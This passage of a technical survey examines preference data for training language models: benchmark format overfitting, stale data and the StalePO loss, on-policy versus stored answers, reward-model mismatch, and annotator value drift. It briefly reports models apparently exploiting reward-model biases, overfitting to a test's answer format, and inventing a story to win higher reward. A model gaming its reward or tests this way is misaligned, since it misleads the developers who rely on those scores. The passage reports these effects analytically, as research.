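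Each of the 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in KKKKK. The instruction doesn't affect which answer is correct, so a reward model that judges the content should do equally well without it. To test this, Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters and tested five Skywork models again.

| Training data | Base model | Original | After deletion | Points lost |
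|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 80K version | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Cleaned 80K version | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |
| 26 million pairs | Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| 26 million pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| All 40 million pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |

The best model lost about 21 questions and the others lost 7 to 9 each. The best model also fell behind the Llama version trained on 26 million pairs, though only by five questions. Wang takes this as a sign of overfitting to the test's format and calls contamination possible but not proven. That seems right, because a model could depend on the repeated letters if its training data contained either JudgeBench or other material in the same style.

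The result also weakens evidence from the previous section. The model with the large drop is the experimental one that Skywork also trained on the rejected pairs with reversed labels. Its higher average may partly reflect a better fit to the tests rather than better labels. The human check of the reversals doesn't depend on any test, so this result doesn't affect it.

Wang also objected that the Skywork paper didn't test whether the reward model helps train a better chatbot. The paper now includes the experiment described earlier, in which a Llama model improved on four chat tests. This partly answers the objection, since a reward model that had only memorized test questions would be unlikely to produce such a gain, but it doesn't explain the drop on JudgeBench.

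Wang is more concerned about the incentive to keep data private. Developers who publish their data expose themselves to checks like Lambert's, while those who don't can report higher scores with little risk. Wang compares this to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad and honest sellers give up. The proposed remedies are to label each model on a leaderboard by how much its developers disclose, to keep some test questions secret, and to judge reward models by the chatbots they help to train, which costs far more. Skywork published the 80,000 pairs used for one release, so outsiders were able to find both the RewardBench questions and the stray marker and say exactly which pairs to remove. It kept the 40 million pairs for the other release private, and Wang could only test the finished model and guess at what it had learned from.

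## When is preference data too old for a newer model?

A correctly labelled pair can still be poor training material. The invented pair about the landlord's deposit might still teach a newer model to give practical advice, but it might also make the model's answers worse and more like Answer A.

### A definition from machine translation

Dhaipule and colleagues faced this problem when Amazon replaced an older translation system with a stronger model. The existing human corrections had been made to the old system's drafts. Translators usually repair a draft rather than start again, so their corrections keep much of its wording. In the English–Hindi data, 55% of the corrections were closer to the old draft than to the new model's translation, and only 24% were closer to the new translation.

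The definition of stale data given earlier can be written exactly. Let y_w be the stored better answer, y_b the current model's own answer, K a set of quality dimensions and Q_k(x, y) the quality of answer y on dimension k. A dataset is stale for a model if, in a considerable share of its pairs, there is a small subset S of K for which

Q_k(x, y_w) > Q_k(x, y_b) for every k in S

Q_k(x, y_w) < Q_k(x, y_b) for every other k in K

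Amazon checks seven dimensions: legality, markup, terminology, local conventions (such as units), style, accuracy and fluency. For the Hindi data, S consists mainly of style and fluency. The company's style guide asks for conversational words, while the new model tended to use formal ones derived from Sanskrit. Strictly, the definition doesn't allow ties, but two translations can both have perfect markup, so in practice it has to be relaxed to allow them.

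Under this definition, whether data is stale depends on the model, not on the data's age. A file from last month is stale for a model that already writes better answers than the file contains, while a file from 2022 may be fine for a very small model. If the model now does better than the stored answer on every dimension, S is empty and the model can learn nothing more from that answer.

### How DPO can go wrong

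The DPO loss depends only on how much log-probability the chosen answer has gained relative to the rejected one, measured from the reference model. The table shows two policies after training with β = 0.1. Each log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen answer | +10 | −10 |
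| Log-ratio of the rejected answer | −10 | −30 |
| β × difference | 2 | 2 |
| DPO loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Change in the chosen answer's probability | About 22,000 times higher | About 22,000 times lower |

If the chosen answer is better than anything the model would write, Policy 1 is preferable. If the chosen answer is stale, Policy 1 has become far more likely to write an inferior answer, while Policy 2 has become less likely to write either old answer, especially the worse one. DPO gives both policies the same loss. It also has no term for y_b, so it does not directly protect the better answers that the model could already write.

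Training can also stall on answers that the model would almost never write. The size of each DPO update is proportional to σ(−d), where d is β times the difference between the log-ratios. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.12 for the policies in the table. At d = 10 it is about 0.00005, and learning from that pair has practically stopped. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), a paper on training small models with a stronger model's stored answers, warns that early updates can push the log-ratios this far before the small model has properly learned to tell the two answers apart. *P²-DPO* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, argues that the update vanishes for any chosen answer that the reference model would almost never produce. That claim is too broad, because the factor starts at 0.5 however unlikely the answer is.

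*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* suggests, much as Rafailov and colleagues do, having the model imitate the chosen answers before DPO begins. That makes sense when the answers come from a stronger model, but with stale answers the model would begin by imitating text worse than its own.

### StalePO's three parts

Dhaipule and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with one designed for stale pairs:

L = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l) + λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_b | x) / π_θ(y_b | x)))

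Here r_w and r_l are β times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, with a small correction explained below.

The first part, σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l), rewards lowering the probability of both answers, with a larger drop for the rejected one. Without the correction, it is −0.15 for Policy 1 in the table above and −0.61 for Policy 2. Lower is better, so this loss ranks Policy 2, which moves away from the stale answer, above Policy 1.

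The second part is an anchor, which is zero as long as the policy is at least as likely as before to write its own original answer, y_b. If that probability halves, the anchor adds log 2 (about 0.69) times the weight λ.

The third part is the correction inside r_w and r_l. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it measures how far the policy's predictions have moved from the reference model's. It is needed because a policy could satisfy the other two parts while putting nearly all its probability on a few words at each step, which would make its writing less varied.

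Amazon tested the method on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. It trained the model on about 24,000 English–Hindi pairs, each with a human correction as the chosen answer and the old system's draft as the rejected one. A classifier had picked out corrections that made the style more conversational or fixed the punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged 5,000 test segments, marking each pass or fail on the seven dimensions. The table gives the change from the model before this training, in percentage points. "All seven" is the share of segments that passed on every dimension.

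| Training | Style | Accuracy | Fluency | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +2.0 | +1.5 | +12.1 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Downward part only | +2.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Anchor only, added to DPO | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Token-level part only, added to DPO | +1.4 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Downward part and anchor | +15.4 | −6.4 | +16.9 | +7.4 |
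| StalePO (all three) | +20.9 | −5.4 | +16.5 | +14.9 |

DPO's −0.4 is well within its variation between test runs (1.3 points), so it gained almost nothing from 24,000 human corrections but didn't noticeably harm the model. The downward part and the anchor achieve half the gain without the third part, although Dhaipule and colleagues describe all three as jointly necessary.

The method lowered accuracy by 5.4 points because the model had learned to simplify and sometimes did so where it shouldn't have. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a smaller loss of 3.5 points, mostly from minor stretches of text left in English, and an overall gain of 13.8 points. That may be a good trade-off for a shop's product pages, but it probably isn't for medical instructions.

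Old corrections can also mislead when they are used to evaluate models. BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference text, rose by 8.4 points for the model that imitated the corrections. It fell by about one point for StalePO, which had the lowest BLEU score of any method. A team that scored models against its old corrections would have rejected StalePO, even though it was the best model.

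### Does this apply to chat?

The definition and the arithmetic of the DPO loss don't depend on translation, so both apply to chat, but the size of the gain may differ. A corrected translation usually shares much of its text with the draft, so comparing the two shows which words the correction changed. Two chat answers from different models can differ in content, structure, length and tone at once, and a single label doesn't show which of these differences led the annotator to prefer one answer.

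Amazon also knew where its old corrections were still better and filtered for those cases. On English–Turkish, with 10,000 unfiltered pairs and a stronger starting model, the gain was 4.6 points, but human translators did not check it. Most chat datasets lack this information, though the aspect scores in UltraFeedback and the attribute ratings in HelpSteer2 offer a start. Dhaipule and colleagues expect the problem to arise wherever models improve faster than developers can collect new preferences, but leave tests on other tasks to future work.

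### The model's own answers or somebody else's?

Studies of preference data for chat models have mostly tested whether a model learns more from pairs of its own answers (on-policy data) or from answers produced by other sources. None of the five studies below varies only the age of the data, but they do show when stored answers or those from other sources stop helping.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models for two rounds each, using either the stored answers in UltraFeedback or new answers from the model itself. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers.

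| Model and starting point | Own answers' share of wins | Before | After stored pairs | After own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| The same, after a round of stored pairs | 0.66 | 27.7 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, before preference training | 0.40 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| The same, after a round of stored pairs | 0.66 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.23 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
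| The same, after a round of stored pairs | 0.25 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from the stored ones. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own answers as from the stored ones, but after one round of training on the stored pairs, it gained more from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that preference training has two stages. In the first, the model rarely writes a good answer, so it learns little from comparing its own attempts and needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, it writes good answers fairly often and does better by refining them.

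To check this, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama's answers and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. In the second, it gained 8.6 points from Llama's and 3.0 from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr had written neither set, so the reversal can't be explained by whether the answers were its own.

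The second column of the table comes from a test of which stage a model has reached. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two answers from the model with each of two stored answers. If the model's own answers win more than half the comparisons, the rule is to train the model on them. (The paper also prints the formula for this score the other way round, but only this version fits its algorithm and results.) Counting two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the rule picks the better data in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and starting point, though some of these correct predictions concern differences of less than half a point. The exception is Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Its answers won 58% of the comparisons, but it still gained more from training on the stored answers.

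All five are small models from 2023 and 2024. UltraFeedback's answers date from 2023, and Llama-3-8B was already writing better ones in 2024. Almost any general chat model released in late 2026 would write better answers still.

### Answers from a stronger model

Answers from another model aren't necessarily old. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used new answers from Qwen2.5-72B to train much smaller models. A version of Mistral 7B with little training beyond pretraining did clearly better with these answers than with its own. This agrees with the results for Zephyr, but the two findings are hardly independent, since both models come from the Zephyr project.

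For models that had already had more training, the stronger model's answers lost their advantage over the model's own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 46.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen's answers and 48.1 with its own, and Gemma-2-9B reached 65.8 and 68.4. A reward model scored Qwen's answers higher in both cases, so they were apparently better answers, even though training on them produced lower scores. The choice of stronger model also made a large difference, as Gemma reached only 57.2 with answers from Athene-70B.

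*InCo-DPO* addresses this by having the stronger model write only the first two to eight tokens of an answer, which the smaller model then finishes. Results rose to 50.6 for Llama and 71.9 for Gemma, above both alternatives. An example in the paper is a reason for some caution about what improved. A user asks for a specific event, and the smaller model declines to give one. When the stronger model starts the answer with "A few years ago", the smaller model goes on to tell a detailed story and gets a higher reward, though the story may well be invented.

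### Mathematics, stories and weaker sources

The kind of task also matters. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compares training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's stored answers with training it on its own answers, with a Skywork reward model labelling both. On AlpacaEval, training on the model's own answers gave better results in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and programming (7.0), while training on the stored answers gave better results in creative writing (2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3).

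One plausible reason is that a mathematics problem has a right answer, while there are many good ways to tell a story, and answers from a pool of models show more of them. But AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a 3-point difference within a single topic depends on few answers.

An equal mixture of stored answers and the model's own did best overall. On AlpacaEval, Llama scored 27.9 with stored answers, 27.3 with its own and 29.4 with the mixture. The scores for a Tülu 3 8B checkpoint with no earlier preference training were 14.2, 15.2 and 20.6. Variety alone doesn't explain the gain, because asking Llama for deliberately different answers produced more varied but worse ones and lowered its score to 21.4. Keeping only the 40% of stored pairs that the reward model rated best improved the mixture further.

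Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, argue more firmly for using a model's own answers. They trained EuroLLM-9B in seven languages on pairs of its own answers, then repeated the experiment with answers from aya-3B, and concluded that the source of the answers matters, not their quality. Their results don't support so strong a conclusion. Averaged over the seven languages, the multilingual version gained about 0.4 points from its own answers and 0.2 from aya-3B's, and for Danish and Italian aya-3B's answers did better. Aya-3B is also a third of the size of EuroLLM-9B, so its answers may have been worse, and the experiment can't separate the effect of source from that of quality.

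Stored answers may sometimes work better than fresh ones. *CROCO* compared a stored set of EuroLLM's own answers with answers generated continuously during training. On Danish tasks, the stored set raised scores by about 0.6 points, while the continuous version had no measurable effect. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to exploit the reward model's biases. They tested only one language, with fewer answers per prompt in the continuous version, and call the result suggestive. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that even methods called on-policy often collect answers in batches, so the answers are already slightly old when training starts.

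### Do old chosen answers set a ceiling?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the chosen or the rejected answer in a pair matters more. They started from Tülu 3 8B before preference training and sorted the answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality, again with a Skywork reward model. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, raising the chosen answer from the second-lowest level to the highest increased the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best one, changing the rejected answer moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

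In a further experiment, improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap between the chosen and rejected answers roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4. Replacing some of the rejected answers with the model's own, so that 10% of the data was on-policy, raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good and from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

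Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers set a ceiling on what the model can learn. If so, stale pairs would be useless to any model that had overtaken them. But their own formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss allows for exceptions:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset, and ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one good and one poor, and β = 1. The current model gives the good answer 60% of the time. The good answer makes up 50% of the old chosen answers and 20% of the old rejected ones. Its weight is then 0.5 / 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.5, and the poor answer's weight is 0.5 / 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.25. After training, the model gives the good answer 1.5 / 1.75, or 86%, of the time, even though the chosen answers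 are worse on average than those it gave before training.

Now suppose a developer tries to update the dataset by replacing the old rejected answers with the current model's, 60% of which are good. Both weights become 0.5, and the trained model gives the good answer only 50% of the time, down from 60% before training. The same old chosen answers help when they are good more often than the rejected answers, but do harm when the developer labels them as preferred to the current model's better answers.

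The formula assumes that training reaches the minimum and that the two answers in a pair are independent, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the pattern fits the Olmo 3 result described earlier, in which training Olmo to imitate a larger model's answers made it worse, while training it to prefer those answers to a tiny model's made it better.

### Reward models also age

Developers who use reinforcement learning face a different form of this question, because old preference pairs affect the policy only through a reward model. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench whose scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of 16 finished answers. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

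The test was a much poorer guide for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The model began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same preference data would have raised it to 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the reward model test all brought it to about that level, as long as they matched the model being trained. The result fell sharply if the reward model had a different starting model, even for some of the top scorers. It fell less if the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used for PPO.

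The definition of a match is narrow. Tülu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct descend from the same base model, but a reward model built on the latter still counted as a mismatch for Tülu. The experiment covers one policy and only reward models that tokenize text the same way, so it is unclear how far the rule extends.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than download the model itself. This gives public preference pairs an advantage over public reward models, because a developer can use the same pairs to train a new reward model from each new policy, while a downloaded reward model remains tied to the model it started from. The advice matters less for teams such as the one behind Apertus, which used a downloaded reward model to score finished answers, since that is closer to the task for which the test scores were reliable.

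### A test with 200 prompts

A developer can check a dataset for staleness in an afternoon. The method is a simplified version of the one Sun and colleagues used.

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the dataset.
2. Have the current model answer each one, with the settings it would use in practice.
3. Show a judge the new answer and the stored chosen answer, in random order and without saying which is which.
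4. Count how often the stored answer loses.

Suppose it loses 170 times. The loss rate is 170 / 200 = 85%, and its standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The rate for the whole dataset is therefore probably between 80% and 90%. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gained more from its own answers when these won 62 to 69% of comparisons, and they compared against all the stored answers, not just the chosen ones. At 85%, imitating the stored answers would be a mistake, and ordinary DPO on them would be a gamble. The prompts may still be useful with new answers. So may the 15% of pairs in which the stored answer won, about 9,000 in a dataset of 60,000, if the developer can find them with a reward model.

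If the newer model's answers lose to the stored answers about half the time, the results from *SIMPLEMIX* support using a mixture of stored and new answers. If the stored answers usually win, the model is probably at the stage where they help most.

The standard error accounts for sampling variation but not for the judge's mistakes. If the judge picks the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, an observed rate of 85% means a true rate of about 94%. A judge from the same model family as the current model may consistently favor that model's style, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this bias.

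A single rate also hides differences between tasks. If 20 of the 200 prompts ask for creative writing and the stored answers win half of them, the standard error for that group is 11 percentage points, too large to support a decision. A developer who cares about one kind of task should draw a separate sample for it.

Amazon's corrections would probably have failed this test, yet StalePO gained 14.9 points from them. An overall verdict can't show that an answer loses on five dimensions and wins on two, so the judge should also compare the answers on each aspect that matters, such as accuracy, tone and length. The test leaves out the rejected answers, so it can't show whether the difference between the chosen and rejected answers would still move a newer model toward better answers. It also doesn't check whether people today would agree with the original label.

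Even a careful comparison of answers can't establish for certain what training will do. Before discarding or adopting a large dataset, a developer can train two small versions of the model, one with the old pairs and one without, and compare them on tasks outside the dataset.

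## Whose values do older labels record, and do they go out of date?

If both answers to a question about immigration are neutral, the label doesn't reflect the annotator's view of immigration, so a later change in that view can't make the label wrong. How out of date old labels can become therefore depends on what the questions are about and how the paired answers differ.

### What Value Imprint found

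In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted the contents of three datasets by the human values they involve. They drew up seven categories from papers in nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF. They agreed closely on the 200 examples that all five labelled (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

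| Value | Example of a topic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Where to get a flu vaccination | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Which branch of the military is largest | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | Why robbing a dentist is a bad idea | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | A request to insult an ethnic group | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Feeling anxious around people | 6.1% |
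| Well-being and peace | How to lose ten pounds | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | Whether an owner may hit a dog | 3.1% |

The team used these labels to train a small language model, which classified all of HH-RLHF, the WebGPT comparisons and a collection of GPT-4 answers to the Alpaca instructions. When people checked 500 of its classifications, they agreed with 84%.

| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca with GPT-4 |
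|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that all three datasets favor useful information over social and civic values, and they worry about models that learn from such data and are then used in medicine or law enforcement. But the audit mostly measures what users asked about; for example, a question about flu vaccinations counts as information seeking whichever answer is preferred.

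The chosen and rejected columns are almost identical, and the method may partly explain why. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each conversation, roughly 100 words. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation differ only in the last reply, so for longer conversations the classifier probably processed the same text both times. For WebGPT, the team classified only the first of the two answers, whether or not annotators preferred it. *Value Imprint* is therefore a good guide to the topics in these datasets, but it is a poor guide to what the annotators preferred.

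### Do the two answers differ in values?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF as supportive, opposed or neutral on subjects such as abortion, immigration and climate change. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took much the same position and differed in length, tone or writing style.

They also measured how training changes the positions a model expresses, which they call "value drift" in their title. They first trained small Llama and Qwen models to imitate ordinary chat answers, then applied preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. Imitation had the larger effect, in one case raising the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference training as minimal, but some of their own figures show larger changes. On UltraFeedback,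 DPO changed support on climate questions by 1 point, but PPO changed it by 20 and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, by 27.

To find out whether the data or the method was responsible, the team built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, DPO moved the models' positions much further, while PPO still left them almost unchanged. Another study, *Where do LLM values come from*, found that the DPO stage made Olmo 3 7B Instruct less safe after imitation had made it safer. Preference data seems able to change a model's values when the paired answers consistently differ on those values.

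A change in public opinion on immigration would therefore reverse few labels in UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, but changing views of refusals, long answers or an excitable tone could reverse many more.

### Helpfulness and safety in UltraFeedback

*Helpful or Safe?*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, examines how UltraFeedback's binarized labels settle conflicts between helpfulness and safety. The researchers drew 500 pairs at random, scored both answers in each pair with three reward models, and counted how often each model gave the chosen answer the higher score.

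| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, general quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, general quality | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, safety score only | 45.2% |

The safety score comes from a part of ArmoRM trained on the safety dataset BeaverTails. The researchers interpret the low figure as a sign that the labels reflect one compromise between helpfulness and safety, so a developer who wanted a different one would need different labels.

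The gap between about 74% and 45% is far too large to be chance, but the evidence that the labels go against safety is weaker. With 500 pairs, the standard error around 50% is 2.2 points, so 45.2% is only just outside the range that coin tosses would usually produce. The pairs were also sampled at random rather than selected for risky requests, and many UltraFeedback prompts are ordinary tasks that give a safety score little to measure. The figures fit labels that mostly ignore safety at least as well as labels that sacrifice it for other qualities.

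GPT-4 scored four aspects, none of which was safety. The paper's abstract attributes the problem to reducing the four scores to one verdict, but a developer who went back to the original scores would still not find a safety judgment.

### Five reasons for a different label

If someone judges a pair from 2022 again today and picks the other answer, there are at least five possible reasons. Only new guidelines and changed opinions count as value drift.

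Annotation guidelines may differ between companies. NVIDIA asked its annotators to slightly prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. The same people could reasonably pick the longer one for a company without that rule.

Older and newer labels may differ because different people gave them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complicated data into a few recognizable features, on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets. They then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 percentage points, while in Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Arena votes don't favor politeness, though labels in two other datasets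 do. These differences more likely reflect who was judging and why than a change in public attitudes since 2022. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to look for harm, whereas Arena visitors want their own requests answered. The prompts and answers also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators.

An older label may be out of date because the facts have changed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who trusted ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues by email. One of them replied that the policy no longer existed, and the participant lowered their rating of the answer. The participant still wanted accurate answers, so their values hadn't changed.

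Opinions may have changed. After filling in repeated surveys, another participant in the same study noticed how often the chatbot was too affirming and decided to take its praise less seriously. That person might now reject a flattering answer they would once have chosen, even though nothing in it had become false.

Finally, the difference may be noise. An annotator may click on the wrong answer when tired, or pick one without having a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators and found that the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't necessarily cancel it out. Some of the changed verdicts may have another cause, however, because removing annotators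 also changes whose opinions are counted.

These five causes can rarely be told apart afterwards. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the label. Without a date, an annotator number and the guidelines, any of the five could explain a reversed label.

### How OpenAI's rules have changed

The best evidence of drift comes from guidelines, because companies publish and date some of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates in under a year to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The last column gives invented examples of older labels that each update could call into question.

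| Date | Change | Older label in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | "Safe completion" replaces the earlier style of refusal, to make answers near safety limits more helpful and open | A flat refusal beat a careful partial answer |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on self-harm now covers signs of delusions and mania; a new section discourages emotional reliance on the model | "You can always talk to me" beat a suggestion to call a friend |
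| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | An answer fit for adults won, although the user was 15 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on false premises; outdated guidance for models from before the reasoning era removed | An answer that accepted a false premise beat a correction |

The September change matters most for old preference data because refusal is one of the few ways in which paired answers often differ. It would also make it hard to defend a label that favored Answer B, the refusal in the invented pair about the landlord's deposit.

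These updates show when one company, OpenAI, changed its standard, but much of the new text covers subjects that the earlier rules had left open. They don't show what OpenAI told its annotators or whether the public changed its mind, although OpenAI says that some of the September changes followed from its public consultation.

OpenAI also revised the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 so that fewer of its answers would be overly long or full of bullet points. In the Arena votes that Movva and colleagues studied, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 points. Training on those votes would have pushed a model towards the style that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

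### The kidney study

There is much less evidence about changed opinions, and the most careful study comes from medicine. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants repeatedly decided which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, including number of children, years on the waiting list, alcohol use and past violent crimes. The main results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, 132 of whom completed all five sessions. The sessions were up to three days apart, and the study lasted at most two weeks.

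Each session had 60 comparisons. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognize them. For each case, the researchers measured a participant's instability as the share of their answers that differed from their usual one. Someone who saw a case six times and chose Patient A five times would have an instability of 1/6, or about 17%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across cases. It was lowest when seven of the eight characteristics favored the same patient and higher when there were more trade-offs.

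The 20% instability on the hardest cases is more than half of what random guessing would produce. A person who guessed at random six times would depart from their most common answer about 34% of the time on average. But the measure also includes changes within a single session, so it mixes hesitation over a hard choice with change over time.

To separate the two, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well the models agreed. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants came to rely more on the characteristic they considered most important, while others kept changing the weight they gave each characteristic.

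Unstable participants were harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. With a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. These gaps could arise without drift, because an erratic person is hard to predict on any day. The researchers tested for drift more directly by training on one session and predicting later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with time since the training session for three of the four sessions used.

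None of this shows how quickly chat labels go out of date. The kidney study covers days, while HH-RLHF is more than four years old, and a weak trend over two weeks could stop, reverse or speed up over four years. Choosing between two lists of characteristics also differs from judging two pieces of writing. Most importantly, the study follows individuals, whereas a preference dataset pools many people's judgments. If half of the annotators become stricter about refusals and half more lenient, a reward model trained on all their labels may hardly change. Drift matters for a dataset when many people move in the same direction, and the study wasn't designed to detect that.

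### The missing test

The obvious way to measure drift is to give new annotators the old pairs and the original instructions. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest evidence on whether labels go out of date comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of OpenAI's summary comparisons. The researchers worried that their annotators' criteria might gradually shift, so in most batches they included comparisons between summaries from the same basic model and summaries written by people, and counted how often annotators preferred one kind to the other. The rate stayed roughly constant. This suggests the dataset is consistent, but the check covers only one team's annotators during one project, and a constant average can hide individual changes that cancel out.

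The results of relabeling HH-RLHF would be hard to interpret. If new annotators disagreed with 35% of its labels, it would be unclear how much of that disagreement had arisen since the original labeling, because Anthropic's researchers already disagreed with 37% of a sample in 2022. Meta's Community Alignment is a better candidate for relabeling because it keeps the separate judgments of at least ten people on many of its prompts.

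Suppose 200 of those prompts include an answer that stresses sustainability, and that people picked it 15% of the time. Ten judgments on each prompt make 2,000, so the standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points. For the difference between two rounds of the same size, it is about 1.1 points. A rise from 15% to 19% would therefore stand out, although the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, since one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The second round would need people of similar ages and backgrounds from the same five countries. It should also show some pairs twice within a week, to measure the noise.

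### Giving older pairs less weight

Some researchers have developed a remedy without waiting for the measurement. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduced NS-DPO, short for non-stationary direct preference optimization. It is ordinary DPO with a discount for age:

L = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

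The sum runs over all pairs, t is the time step at which an annotator judged the pair, and T is the present. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The newest pairs, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a pair 20 steps older has a weight of 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so it affects training about a third as much as a new pair with the same loss.

The length of a step matters as much as γ. If a step is a month, a pair from April 2022 has a weight of about 0.06 relative to one from December 2026, so the 169,352 pairs in the released HH-RLHF files count for about as much as 9,600 new ones. If a step is a year, the April 2022 pair has a weight above 0.8.

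Son and colleagues also derive a value of γ for a simplified model with d parameters:

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

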